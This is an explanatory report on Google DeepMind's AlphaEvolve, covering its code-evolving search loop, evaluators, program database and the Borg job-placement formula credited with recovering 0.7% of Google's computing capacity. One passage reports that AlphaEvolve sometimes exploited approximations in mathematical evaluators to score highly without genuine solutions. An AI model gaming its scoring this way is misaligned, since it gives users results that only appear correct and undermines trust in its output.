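# AlphaEvolve and the automated optimization of Google's training and data-center infrastructure

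## What is AlphaEvolve, and what did Google say it had achieved?

AlphaEvolve is a system that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to improve computer programs automatically. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to working code, and an automatic test, called the evaluator, runs and scores each new version. The next round of changes starts from the best versions. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and has since used it on open problems in mathematics and on the software and chips behind Google's own services.

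The case for its practical value began with three figures in the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

- 0.7% is the average share of the computing resources in Google's fleet (all the machines in its data centers, taken together) that a new rule for placing jobs on machines keeps usable and that would otherwise go to waste.
- 23% is the average speedup of one kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training and now runs about 1.23 times as fast as it did under the rule that Google's engineers had written.
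- 1% is the cut in Gemini's total training time that followed from the faster kernel.

The numbers have different bases, so they can't be added together. The 1% and the 23% reflect the same improvement, but the 1% is measured against a whole training run, most of which is spent on other operations.

Only Google can measure these results directly, because the fleet and the training runs belong to it. In *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that accompanied the announcement, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) partly explain how the results were measured. They report that measurements across the fleet after deployment confirmed a simulator's predictions for the job-placement rule. They don't explain how they measured the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time.

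### From a training job to the silicon

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Several layers of software and hardware lie between the engineer who starts a training job and the circuits that do the multiplication.

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each computing job to a machine with room for the processor time and memory the job requests. Poor assignments leave resources stranded. For example, a machine whose memory is full can't accept more jobs, even if half its processor capacity is idle. Borg has to choose quickly and can't try every arrangement, so it relies in part on a heuristic, a short rule that makes a good choice but not necessarily the best one.

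Google's engineers write Gemini in JAX, a Python framework for numerical programs. Once a job has its machines, a compiler called XLA translates this code into instructions for a particular chip. It works in stages, and each stage adds detail about the hardware, such as the order of operations and the movement of data in and out of memory.

Engineers write kernels for the most demanding operations by hand because they want more control than a compiler usually gives them. A kernel is code that carries out one operation, and its speed depends heavily on how well it fits the chip. In matrix multiplication, that fit depends largely on tiling, which is how the kernel splits a large multiplication into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory.

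The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip built for neural network arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google also designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), now in its eighth generation. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in one year. New chips create work in the layers above, because the best block sizes depend on the chip's memory and multiplication unit.

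Novikov and colleagues picked one engineering problem at each of these levels. Besides the scheduling rule and the training kernel, they used AlphaEvolve to rewrite compiler output for attention, the operation a model uses to relate the parts of a text to one another, and to simplify an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. In all four, the same few lines run repeatedly for months or years, so a small saving in them recurs every time.

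### Why one percent matters

Small percentages amount to large sums at Google's scale. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, mostly for data centers, servers and chips. That was more than twice as much as a year earlier and 121% of the cash its operations brought in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in all of 2026, as Capital Brief (2026) reported in July. One percent of $200 billion, the midpoint of that range, is $2 billion, and 0.7% is $1.4 billion.

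Those sums are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because capital spending includes land and buildings, the fleet contains machines from many earlier years, and Google has not published a dollar value for any of the three gains. The training gain is easier to measure in time. A 100-day run would end about a day sooner.

Growth also requires more than money. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, regards electricity as the most basic limit on expansion, ahead of chips and manufacturing capacity, according to 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, a Chinese account of Vahdat's interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. A better scheduling rule can recover capacity without a new building or grid connection.

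In the same interview, Vahdat said that Google must roughly double its capacity to serve AI models every six months, and that software probably contributes at least as much to that growth as hardware. At that pace, capacity grows by 0.7% in about two days. The comparison is loose, since Vahdat was speaking of the output of AI models and the 0.7% refers to general computing resources. Still, Google would need many improvements the size of the scheduling rule to sustain such growth. The rule keeps working as the fleet grows, so the 0.7% becomes a larger saving, provided the mix of jobs does not change so much that the rule no longer fits it.

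### Machine learning in Google's data centers before AlphaEvolve

Google had used machine learning on its own infrastructure for almost a decade by then. In 2016 DeepMind reported that neural networks trained on sensor readings from data centers had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At first the networks recommended settings to human operators. By 2018 a later version controlled the cooling equipment directly, though operators could take over.

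Chip layout came next, in 2021, when Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system that learned by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks, a job that takes human designers weeks or months. Google used the method for its TPUs. Other specialists questioned whether it beat existing commercial tools, and the dispute lasted years, partly because outsiders could not rerun the work on Google's own chip designs. Outsiders also cannot rerun AlphaEvolve's work on Google's infrastructure.

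Both projects used a trained neural network to make decisions, whereas AlphaEvolve produces ordinary code that an engineer can read before it runs on a live system. Novikov and colleagues write that Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule to one based on deep reinforcement learning (a neural network trained by trial and error) because AlphaEvolve's rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy.

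The idea of searching for code with a language model came from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. A language model wrote versions of a short Python function, an evaluator scored them, and the better ones went back into the model's prompt as examples. FunSearch found new constructions for the cap set problem in combinatorics, where the goal is to choose the most points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It also found rules for bin packing, which means fitting items into as few containers as possible. Assigning jobs to machines is a version of bin packing with two quantities to fit, processor time and memory.

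FunSearch could not have handled most of Google's engineering problems, for reasons that are fairly clear from Novikov and colleagues' comparison of it with AlphaEvolve.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
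| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Yes |
| Scores it can optimize | One | Several at once |

FunSearch's testing limit ruled out optimizing TPU kernels, because measuring a kernel's speed requires running it on a TPU. FunSearch also worked only on Python code, which excluded circuit designs. The most far-reaching difference in the table is that AlphaEvolve gets better results when Google gives it a better language model, whereas FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones.

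### From internal tool to commercial product

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. An early version of the system had already found the scheduling rule, which had been in production for over a year and so was deployed by the spring of 2024 at the latest. The 0.7% figure therefore described a long-running change. The announcement also promised early access for selected academics.

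On 9 December 2025, Google offered AlphaEvolve in a private preview to customers of Google Cloud, its computing rental business. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) supported the offer with the same three figures as in May.

Google DeepMind published new results on 7 May 2026 in a one-year report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It said the system had moved from pilot testing to "a core component of our infrastructure", and that chip designers were using it regularly on the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), where earlier work had taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's large databases, it had cut by 20% the ratio of data physically written to data that users asked to store. It had also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space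 software takes up by nearly 9%.

These percentages are larger than 0.7% and 1%, but their value is harder to judge because each refers to one component or one ratio, and Google did not say what share of its total costs the component accounts for. A 20% improvement in how a database writes its files could be worth more to the company than the scheduling rule, or much less. The report also did not update the three original figures, so it is unclear whether the scheduling rule still recovers 0.7% of a fleet that has since grown and changed.

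Google made AlphaEvolve available to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026. The customer supplies an evaluator and a seed program, which is the working code from which the search starts. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists many results from outside companies and laboratories. For Google's own infrastructure, it repeats the TPU, Spanner and compiler results from May.

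Google DeepMind's related research also includes quantum computing. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 23 November 2026) describes teams of AI agents that improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Sergey Shirobokov is also one of AlphaEvolve's developers, but this work is not about running Google's data centers.

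### Compounding and imitation

AlphaEvolve's savings, even one of 1%, matter beyond Google's costs because the system runs on Gemini, and one of its results made Gemini cheaper to train. If cheaper training leads to better models, and better models find larger savings, the result could be a compounding gain, meaning an improvement that makes later improvements larger, cheaper or sooner. A one-time gain raises capacity once and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. Taken alone, the scheduling rule is a one-time gain, because it recovers the same 0.7% of the fleet each year rather than an additional 0.7%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" in 2025 and estimated that such improvements take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The main thing to establish is whether the gains compound, and how fast.

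It also matters who can get these savings. If only Google can run this kind of search to good effect, because it owns the models, the chips and the data centers together, even modest savings widen its lead over other AI developers. If rivals can build or rent an equivalent, the savings spread through the industry and the lead stays about the same. Since July 2026 anyone with a Google Cloud account has been able to rent the search itself, but the account does not include the simulator of Google's fleet, the record of its past workloads or the TPUs on which Google timed the kernel.

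## How does AlphaEvolve find a better program?

AlphaEvolve makes many edits to a working program and builds on the versions that score well. The language model can be wrong most of the time, because the evaluator tests every edit before the search builds on it. Novikov and colleagues describe a loop of six steps:

1. The program database supplies a parent, which is the program to change, and several other good programs as inspiration.
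2. The prompt sampler, a component that assembles text for the language model, combines these programs into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model reads the prompt and proposes an edit.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
6. The database stores the child with its scores, and the child can now become a parent.

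Many of these loops run at once. A controller passes work to the models and evaluators without waiting for the slowest candidate, to test as many ideas as possible within a computing budget.

### What the user provides

The user starts with a seed program and marks the code that AlphaEvolve may change with one comment line before it and another after it. The rest of the program stays fixed. The user also writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more named numbers. AlphaEvolve tries to raise these numbers, so a user who wants a shorter running time has `evaluate` return the time with a minus sign.

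A small invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a company stores files on disks that hold 10 units each. The files arrive one at a time, and the company wants to fill as few disks as possible. Its seed program is a single function:

```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def priority(size, free):
    return 0
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

Here `size` is the size of the new file and `free` is the space left on a disk. The fixed code calls the function for each disk in use that has enough room, then puts the file on the disk for which the function returns the highest value. It breaks ties by choosing the oldest disk, and opens a new disk only when the file doesn't fit on any disk in use. The seed returns 0 for every disk, so the file always goes on the oldest disk with enough room.

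The company's evaluator runs the rule on two lists of files. List A has sizes 5, 7, 3 and 5, and list B has sizes 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2. Each list adds up to 20 units, so the best possible result is two disks per list. The score is the negative of the total number of disks used. The seed needs three disks for each list, so it scores −6.

Novikov and colleagues allow a seed this crude, provided the program is complete and runs. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, for the commercial service, advises customers against submitting a program that is already close to optimal, because the search has little room to improve it.

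AlphaEvolve can't change the code outside the markers, so it also can't raise a program's score by changing how programs are scored. Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* gives the example of packing 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Gemini can rewrite the packing method, but not the code that checks whether circles overlap.

Google runs the models, the database and the prompt sampler for its cloud customers, who run the evaluator themselves (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*). They run it on their own machines, which could be a laptop, a private cluster or a supercomputer (InfoQ, 2026). Customers can therefore keep their test data private, but they have to share the seed program with Google because the models need to read it.

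### From prompt to edit

A prompt contains the parent program, a few earlier programs with their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. Users can add background material such as equations, code or research papers. They can also give alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and AlphaEvolve picks among them at random to vary the prompts.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the step with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier version with an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one with 0.862. The model suggests that the network is too small, increases the number of layer blocks from three to six, and replaces the training method with a variant that discourages very large weights.

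The model has to reply in a search-and-replace format. Each edit contains a passage copied exactly from the current program and its replacement. For the disk rule, an edit could search for `return 0` and replace it with `return size - free`. One reply can contain several edits to distant parts of a file, and the model doesn't have to copy out hundreds of unchanged lines. When the code is very short or needs a complete rewrite, users can have the model return the whole block instead.

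Older evolutionary search methods changed programs using operations that people defined in advance, such as randomly swapping two pieces of code. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its edits usually follow the rules of the programming language and often reflect a recognizable idea. Each candidate takes more computation to produce but is far more likely to be worth testing.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve divided the work between Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many candidates quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. The cheaper model also added variety. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that runs with only the most capable model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. Google Cloud customers can now combine two Gemini models and set the share of requests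 each receives, but since 26 October 2026 the default has been a single Gemini 4 model.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. In an extra step, a language model suggests new instructions and background for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve keeps these suggestions in a second database, much as it keeps programs. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they score a suggestion, though the obvious way would be to look at the programs it leads to.

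### Two generations of the disk rule

Suppose the models propose three edits to the seed in the first generation and one more edit in the second. The table shows the line that replaces `return 0` in each edit.

| Generation | New line | Disks for list A | Disks for list B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | `return 0` | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| 1 | `return size - free` | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| 1 | `return free - size` | 3 | 2 | −5 |
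| 1 | `return 1 / (free - size)` | crashes | not run | −100,000 |
| 2 | `return 100 if free == size else free - size` | 2 | 2 | −4 |

With the first edit, the program puts each file on the disk where it leaves the smallest gap. This works on list A, where the file of size 3 exactly fills the disk that already holds the file of size 7. On list B, it leaves a gap of one unit on each of two disks, so the last file, of size 2, needs a third disk.

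The second edit instead picks the disk with the most space left. List B now fits on two disks, but list A needs three.

The third edit is a reasonable attempt to favor small gaps, but it divides by zero when a file fits exactly, so the evaluator gives it a very low score. In the circle-packing tutorial, Google's evaluator also returns a short explanation of what went wrong, which goes into later prompts so the model can avoid the mistake.

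Both working edits score −5. In the second generation, one is the parent and the other appears in the prompt as inspiration, so the prompt contains two rules that succeed in different ways. The model combines them into a rule that puts each file on a disk it fills exactly, if there is one, and otherwise on the disk where it leaves the largest gap. The combined rule needs four disks, the fewest possible.

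FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, found a similar rule in real experiments. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) started from the smallest-gap rule, known as best fit. Many of the rules FunSearch produced used the smallest gap only when the fit was very tight and otherwise left more room, which avoids small gaps that nothing will ever fill.

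Two lists of files are far too few for a real search, since a rule could do well on them by luck. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore tested their rule on held-out data, which the search had not used. On the set with the smallest problems, best fit used 5.81% more containers than the theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 5.30% more. On the set with the largest problems in the same benchmark, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%, even though the search had used only small problems.

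### Scoring thousands of candidates

Most candidates are no better than their parents, so testing each one fully wastes most of the computing time. AlphaEvolve lets the user arrange tests in order of difficulty, which Novikov and colleagues call an evaluation cascade. It runs a small, quick test on every candidate first, and only those that do well go on to the next. The disk company could try each rule on its two short lists, then use a list of a million files to test only the rules that scored at least −5.

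The checks within each test follow a similar order. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends checking first that the code is valid and safe to run, then that it gives correct answers, and only then how well it performs. This order keeps programs with syntax errors off the expensive hardware.

The score also has to distinguish programs that nearly succeed from those that are far off. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five correctness tests, because a plain fail would hide how close it is. Georgiev and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for a way to arrange cylinders so that each one touches all the others. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful searches than a count of touching pairs, because it rises as two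 cylinders approach each other.

If partial credit lets speed make up for wrong answers, the search may settle on a fast program that doesn't work. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* therefore tells customers to give every incorrect program a failing score, however fast it is. This conflicts with the advice to award 0.8. One way to reconcile them is to give partial credit for correctness during the search but accept only fully correct programs at the end.

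Even a strict evaluator can have loopholes. Some of the mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied required a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited such approximations to get high scores without a genuine solution. The search is guided only by the prompt and the score, so it can go wrong wherever the score differs from what the user wants.

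Users often care about several quantities, such as speed and memory use, which they can combine into one score or return as separate scores. With separate scores, the cloud service tracks the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program found so far beats on one score without doing worse on another. If the disk company scored its two lists separately, both −5 rules would be on the frontier until the combined rule replaced them. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores at most, because with many more, almost every program is best at something and the scores do little to guide the search.

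Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so the model's prompts contain a wider range of ideas.

### Why the database keeps weaker programs

A search can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no small edit improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Getting past it may require starting from a program that currently scores lower. The simplest database, which would keep only the best program found so far, would have discarded that program.

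AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods for keeping a varied collection. One is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with the design of robots. A user who wants a fast robot first chooses some traits other than speed, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. The ranges form a grid, with one cell for short, light robots, another for short, heavy robots, and so on. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

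1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy the robot in it.
2. Change the copy slightly.
3. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the robot already there.

A tall, heavy robot thus competes only with other tall, heavy robots, and it is kept even if a short, light one is twice as fast. Keeping varied designs also helps find the single best one, because changing a robot in one cell can produce the best robot yet in a distant cell. Mouret and Clune reported better overall solutions than standard methods found, though they described their experiments as preliminary.

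*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of traits for programs. The cloud service instead uses the scores as traits and keeps the best program for each score. With either method, the largest-gap rule for disks would have a good chance of being kept alongside the smallest-gap rule, and the combined rule needed both.

The other method divides the programs into separate populations, called islands. In one large population, descendants of an early leader can soon crowd out the other programs. Islands slow this down because each has its own leader. Novikov and colleagues say only that a combination of islands and MAP-Elites inspired AlphaEvolve's database, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's islands in detail.

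Each FunSearch island began with a copy of the seed program. To build a prompt, the system picked an island at random and took two programs from it, then added the resulting program to the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This meant good ideas could spread between islands, but only every few hours, so each island had time to develop its own.

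Within an island, FunSearch grouped programs whose scores matched on every test. The two −5 rules would fall into different groups, because one needs two disks for list A and three for list B, while the other needs three for A and two for B. FunSearch chose a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T*, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. It then chose a program from the group, favoring shorter ones.

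With *T* = 1, this formula gives the −4 rule a 53% chance of being picked from the four working disk rules, each −5 rule a 20% chance and the seed a 7% chance. With *T* = 0.5, the −4 rule's chance rises to 78% and the seed's falls to about 1%. FunSearch lowered the temperature gradually as an island filled up, then raised it again and repeated the cycle, so the search alternated between exploring weaker programs and concentrating on the best ones.

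### Fewer candidates and longer tests

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve share the same basic loop, but FunSearch ran about a million short tests, while AlphaEvolve runs only thousands of longer ones. FunSearch's prompts contained little besides two earlier versions of the function it was changing. A typical FunSearch run had 15 processes requesting code from the model and 150 evaluators testing it on CPUs.

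Stronger models and fuller prompts make each of AlphaEvolve's candidate programs more promising, so the system can spend longer testing each one. Novikov and colleagues put the feasible limit at around 100 compute-hours per candidate. At that limit, testing 1,000 candidates would take 1,000 machines a little over four days, and testing a million would take the same machines more than 11 years.

Each long test has to be split across many machines, because improvements build on one another. In its search for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive mutations to produce a much-changed program. If each test took 100 hours, that chain would take about two months. Google Cloud advises customers to keep each test to roughly ten minutes, and a test of 100 compute-hours would need 600 machines to finish in that time.

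A longer test also allows the candidate program to be a search method itself. In most of their work on mathematical constructions, Georgiev and colleagues gave each candidate a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and scored it by the quality of the best construction it found. A single slow request to a language model could therefore lead to millions of fast trials by ordinary code. Successful candidates tended to explore widely early in a search and to make fine adjustments to an already good solution later.

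### The need for an automatic evaluator

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it can work only on problems for which someone can write an automatic evaluator. Computing suits it well because a program's speed, memory use and output are easy to measure. In the natural sciences, many experiments need a laboratory and a person to run them, so a search that requires thousands of tests is not feasible. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues had not optimized AlphaEvolve to rely on such judgments.

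Google Cloud also tells its customers that AlphaEvolve can't do the search if a person has to judge each candidate. For matters of taste, Google Cloud suggests having an expert repeatedly choose the better of two results, fitting a statistical model to those choices, and using the model as the evaluator. The search then optimizes a prediction of the expert's opinion and can exploit any errors in that prediction.

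An automatic score isn't necessarily the right one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their goals before the system produced valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in just a few hours, but many of their problems came with a precise quantity to maximize.

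Engineering problems often fall between these cases. The goal may be clear, but the direct test may be too slow, expensive or dangerous to repeat thousands of times. The user then has to build a simulation or find a more practical measurement that predicts the real result. Google needed a simulator for its scheduling rule because it could not reasonably test thousands of candidate rules on the machines that run its services.

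## How did it recover 0.7% of Google's computing capacity?

AlphaEvolve found a short formula that Borg, Google's scheduler, now uses when it chooses a machine for a new job. The formula steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave another stranded.

### How Borg chooses a machine

Google groups its machines into cells, each with its own central Borg controller. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that the median cell had about 10,000 machines and that several cells received more than 10,000 tasks a minute.

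A task is one running copy of a program. Wilkes (2015), in *Cluster management at Google*, gives the example of a simple web server that requests 0.1 of a CPU core, 100 megabytes of memory and 100 megabytes of disk for each copy. Together, 10,000 copies request 1,000 cores and a terabyte of memory, but Borg places each copy separately. Novikov and colleagues call each task a job.

Borg chooses a machine for each task in two steps. It first looks for feasible machines, which have enough free resources and meet any special requirements, such as a particular type of processor. It then scores the feasible machines and picks the best. To save time, Borg examines machines in random order and stops once it has found enough feasible ones to compare. It also reuses old scores and scores identical tasks only once. These shortcuts let Borg place a cell's entire workload from scratch in a few hundred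 seconds, a job it had not finished after three days without them.

Besides packing machines well, Borg tries to avoid evicting less important tasks and spreads tasks out so that one power failure doesn't stop them all. When placing the virtual machines (VMs) that Google rents to cloud customers, Borg compares host machines on one criterion at a time and uses the next only to break ties. Packing is among the last criteria, according to *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024). Novikov and colleagues say only that their rule works alongside other objectives. If packing ranks equally low for Google's other jobs, their rule decides only between machines that tie on everything more important, which limits what any packing rule can gain.

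### Packing items with two sizes

A job has at least two sizes, its CPU request and its memory request, whereas a file on a disk has only one. A machine with *P* free CPUs and *Q* gigabytes of free memory can hold a set of jobs only if their CPU requests total at most *P* and their memory requests total at most *Q* gigabytes. Mathematicians call the problem of fitting jobs onto machines under these limits vector bin packing, because a list of numbers (a vector) describes each item (a job) and each bin (a machine).

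Finding the best packing is hard even with a full list of jobs, and Borg doesn't have one. Jobs arrive one at a time, and Borg usually doesn't know how long they will run. *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing* (Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes) notes that Borg can also rarely move a job that has started. A heuristic therefore has to judge each placement by the resources it leaves for future jobs.

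### The rule that AlphaEvolve found

The rule calculates two fractions for each feasible machine. Let *c* be the job's CPU request divided by the machine's free CPUs, and let *m* be its memory request divided by the machine's free memory. Then:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, meaning the score closest to zero. The variables *c* and *m* are named "residuals" in the published code, but they measure the share of free capacity that the job would take, not the share it would leave.

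Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Machine | Free before | *c* | *m* | *c* + *m* | *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| B | 16 CPUs, 10 GB | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.6 | −7.5 | 14 CPUs, 2 GB |
| C | 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 | 6 CPUs, 24 GB |

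Machine C ranks first. Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 14 CPUs and only 2 GB of memory. No later job that needs more than 2 GB could run there, so most of those CPUs would probably be stranded.

The sum *c* + *m* favors machines with plenty of room, because it is smaller when the job takes a smaller share of the free resources. This sum is the only reason C beats A.

The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* favors machines whose free resources are in the same proportion as the job's request. The ratio *m*/*c* equals the job's memory per CPU divided by the machine's free memory per CPU. The job needs 4 GB per CPU. A and C have exactly that much free, so both ratios equal 1 and their sum is 2, the lowest possible value. B has only 0.625 GB free per CPU, which makes *m*/*c* 6.4. The rule needs both ratios because *m*/*c* grows when memory would run out first, and *c*/*m* grows when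 CPUs would.

The balance between *c* and *m* usually affects the score more than how much room the machine has. A job can't take more than all of a machine's free capacity, so *c* + *m* is never more than 2, but *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* has no upper limit. If the two fractions are equal, the lowest possible score is −4, when the job fills the machine completely. If one fraction is more than about 3.7 times the other, the score is below −4, so the machine ranks below any machine with equal fractions, however much room it has.

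Now suppose a second job needs 12 CPUs and 4 GB of memory. Only B has enough CPUs. Because the first job went to C, B still has its 10 GB and can take the second job. If the first job had gone to B, the second would have to wait, even though B would still have 14 free CPUs.

### Best fit and Google's earlier rules

With two resources, best fit can measure the gap it minimizes in several ways. For the first job, it picks B if it measures only memory and A if it measures only CPUs. Choosing the machine with the largest *c* + *m* gives A by a narrow margin.

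Putting the small job on A would keep C free for a large job. AlphaEvolve's rule puts it on C, so no machine has room for a later job that needs 8 CPUs and 32 GB. The rule reduces stranding but can leave no room for large jobs, and which effect is larger depends on the jobs that arrive.

Borg's engineers had faced the same choice before. Borg's first scoring method spread jobs across all machines, which left each machine with spare capacity for sudden increases in load but made large jobs hard to place. Best fit made large jobs easier to place, but its tight packing caused trouble when users or Borg misjudged how much a job needed. Tight packing was particularly bad for batch jobs that request very little CPU and run on whatever is idle. By 2015, Google had adopted a hybrid rule meant to reduce stranding, which Verma and colleagues report packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best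 fit.

Others had therefore worked on this problem before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's search started from the rule then in production, so the 0.7% comes on top of whatever that rule already saved. Novikov and colleagues don't show the earlier rule or say how it compared with best fit. The gain is much smaller than the 3–5% from the hybrid rule, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

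### From the simulator to the fleet

Google DeepMind scored candidate rules in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of the fleet that recorded the jobs and the available capacity. It tested the best rule on held-out data from more recent workloads. The rule beat the one in production, so Google deployed it across the fleet and measured the results.

Novikov and colleagues don't name the simulator, but Google has at least two that could do this kind of work. Fauxmaster contains a complete copy of the code that runs Borg's central controller and can load the saved state of a real cell. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a "digital twin" of Borg that also starts from saved states. The twin takes 1 to 18 hours to produce a single result, and extra computers don't help because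 the steps have to run in order. At 18 hours per test, ten successive generations of rules would take more than a week.

The held-out test guards against a rule that suits only the old snapshots. Using recent workloads makes the test stricter because the mix of jobs changes over time. But the test and the search both use the simulator, so a mistake in the simulator could make a poor rule look good in both. The most important evidence is therefore Google's reported measurements from after deployment, which agreed with the simulator.

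### Why a bad rule could do only limited harm

Even a bad rule could not put a job on an unsuitable machine, because the rule only ranks machines that have already passed Borg's feasibility check. If the formula's sign were reversed, Borg would send the first job in the example to B, the worst choice, but the job would still run correctly. Novikov and colleagues therefore describe the rule's decisions as "effectively correct by construction." A bad rule could still waste a lot of capacity and keep other jobs waiting.

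The code could also fail. For example, the published formula divides by zero if a job requests no memory, but anyone who reads it can spot this and add a check. An engineer can work out by hand why a job went to C and not to B. This is harder in a deep reinforcement learning system, where the reason is spread over a neural network's many numbers.

Google had tried such a system on Borg using AlphaZero, a program best known for playing board games. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that AlphaZero reduced the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19% in experimental trials. Google DeepMind argued that hand-written rules had to be "one size to best fit all", whereas AlphaZero could create separate rules for different mixes of work. AlphaEvolve's formula is again a single rule for the whole fleet.

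The 19% is the best result from a trial, not an average, and it is a share of the underused hardware, not of all hardware, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.7%. If 3.7% of the hardware had been underused, a 19% cut would have recovered 0.7% of the total. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether AlphaZero was the deep reinforcement learning approach that AlphaEvolve's rule beat, and they give no figures for the comparison.

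Google does use some machine learning in Borg. Ling and colleagues built a model into the scheduler that predicts how long a virtual machine will run. Each prediction typically takes 9 microseconds, and the model generally uses too little processor time and memory to measure. Ordinary code then uses the prediction to rank machines, so an engineer can still follow how the scheduler reached a decision, though not how the model reached its prediction.

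### What the percentage measures

Recovering 0.7% of capacity in a cell of 10,000 identical machines would be equivalent to adding 70 machines. Google benefits when it has jobs waiting for that capacity or can put off buying machines. The same improvement would have little immediate value in a half-empty cell.

The rule deals with both CPUs and memory, and Google doesn't explain how it combines them into one percentage. In a fleet with 1,000 CPUs and 4,000 GB of memory, recovering 7 CPUs and 28 GB would be a gain of 0.7% in both. Recovering 14 CPUs and no memory would also average 0.7%, but it would be worth much less to a company short of memory. Instead of averaging, Google could weight each resource by its cost, or count how many fewer machines it needs for the same work.

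This choice can change the result considerably. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes compared four ways to measure how well a scheduler packs jobs:

- Aggregate utilization is the share of each resource that jobs have been allocated. It can't distinguish between two schedulers that both place every job, and it hides stranding.
- Hole filling counts how many units of a fixed size would fit into the gaps that remain.
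- Workload inflation adds work until the cluster can't take any more.
- Cluster compaction removes machines until the work no longer fits.

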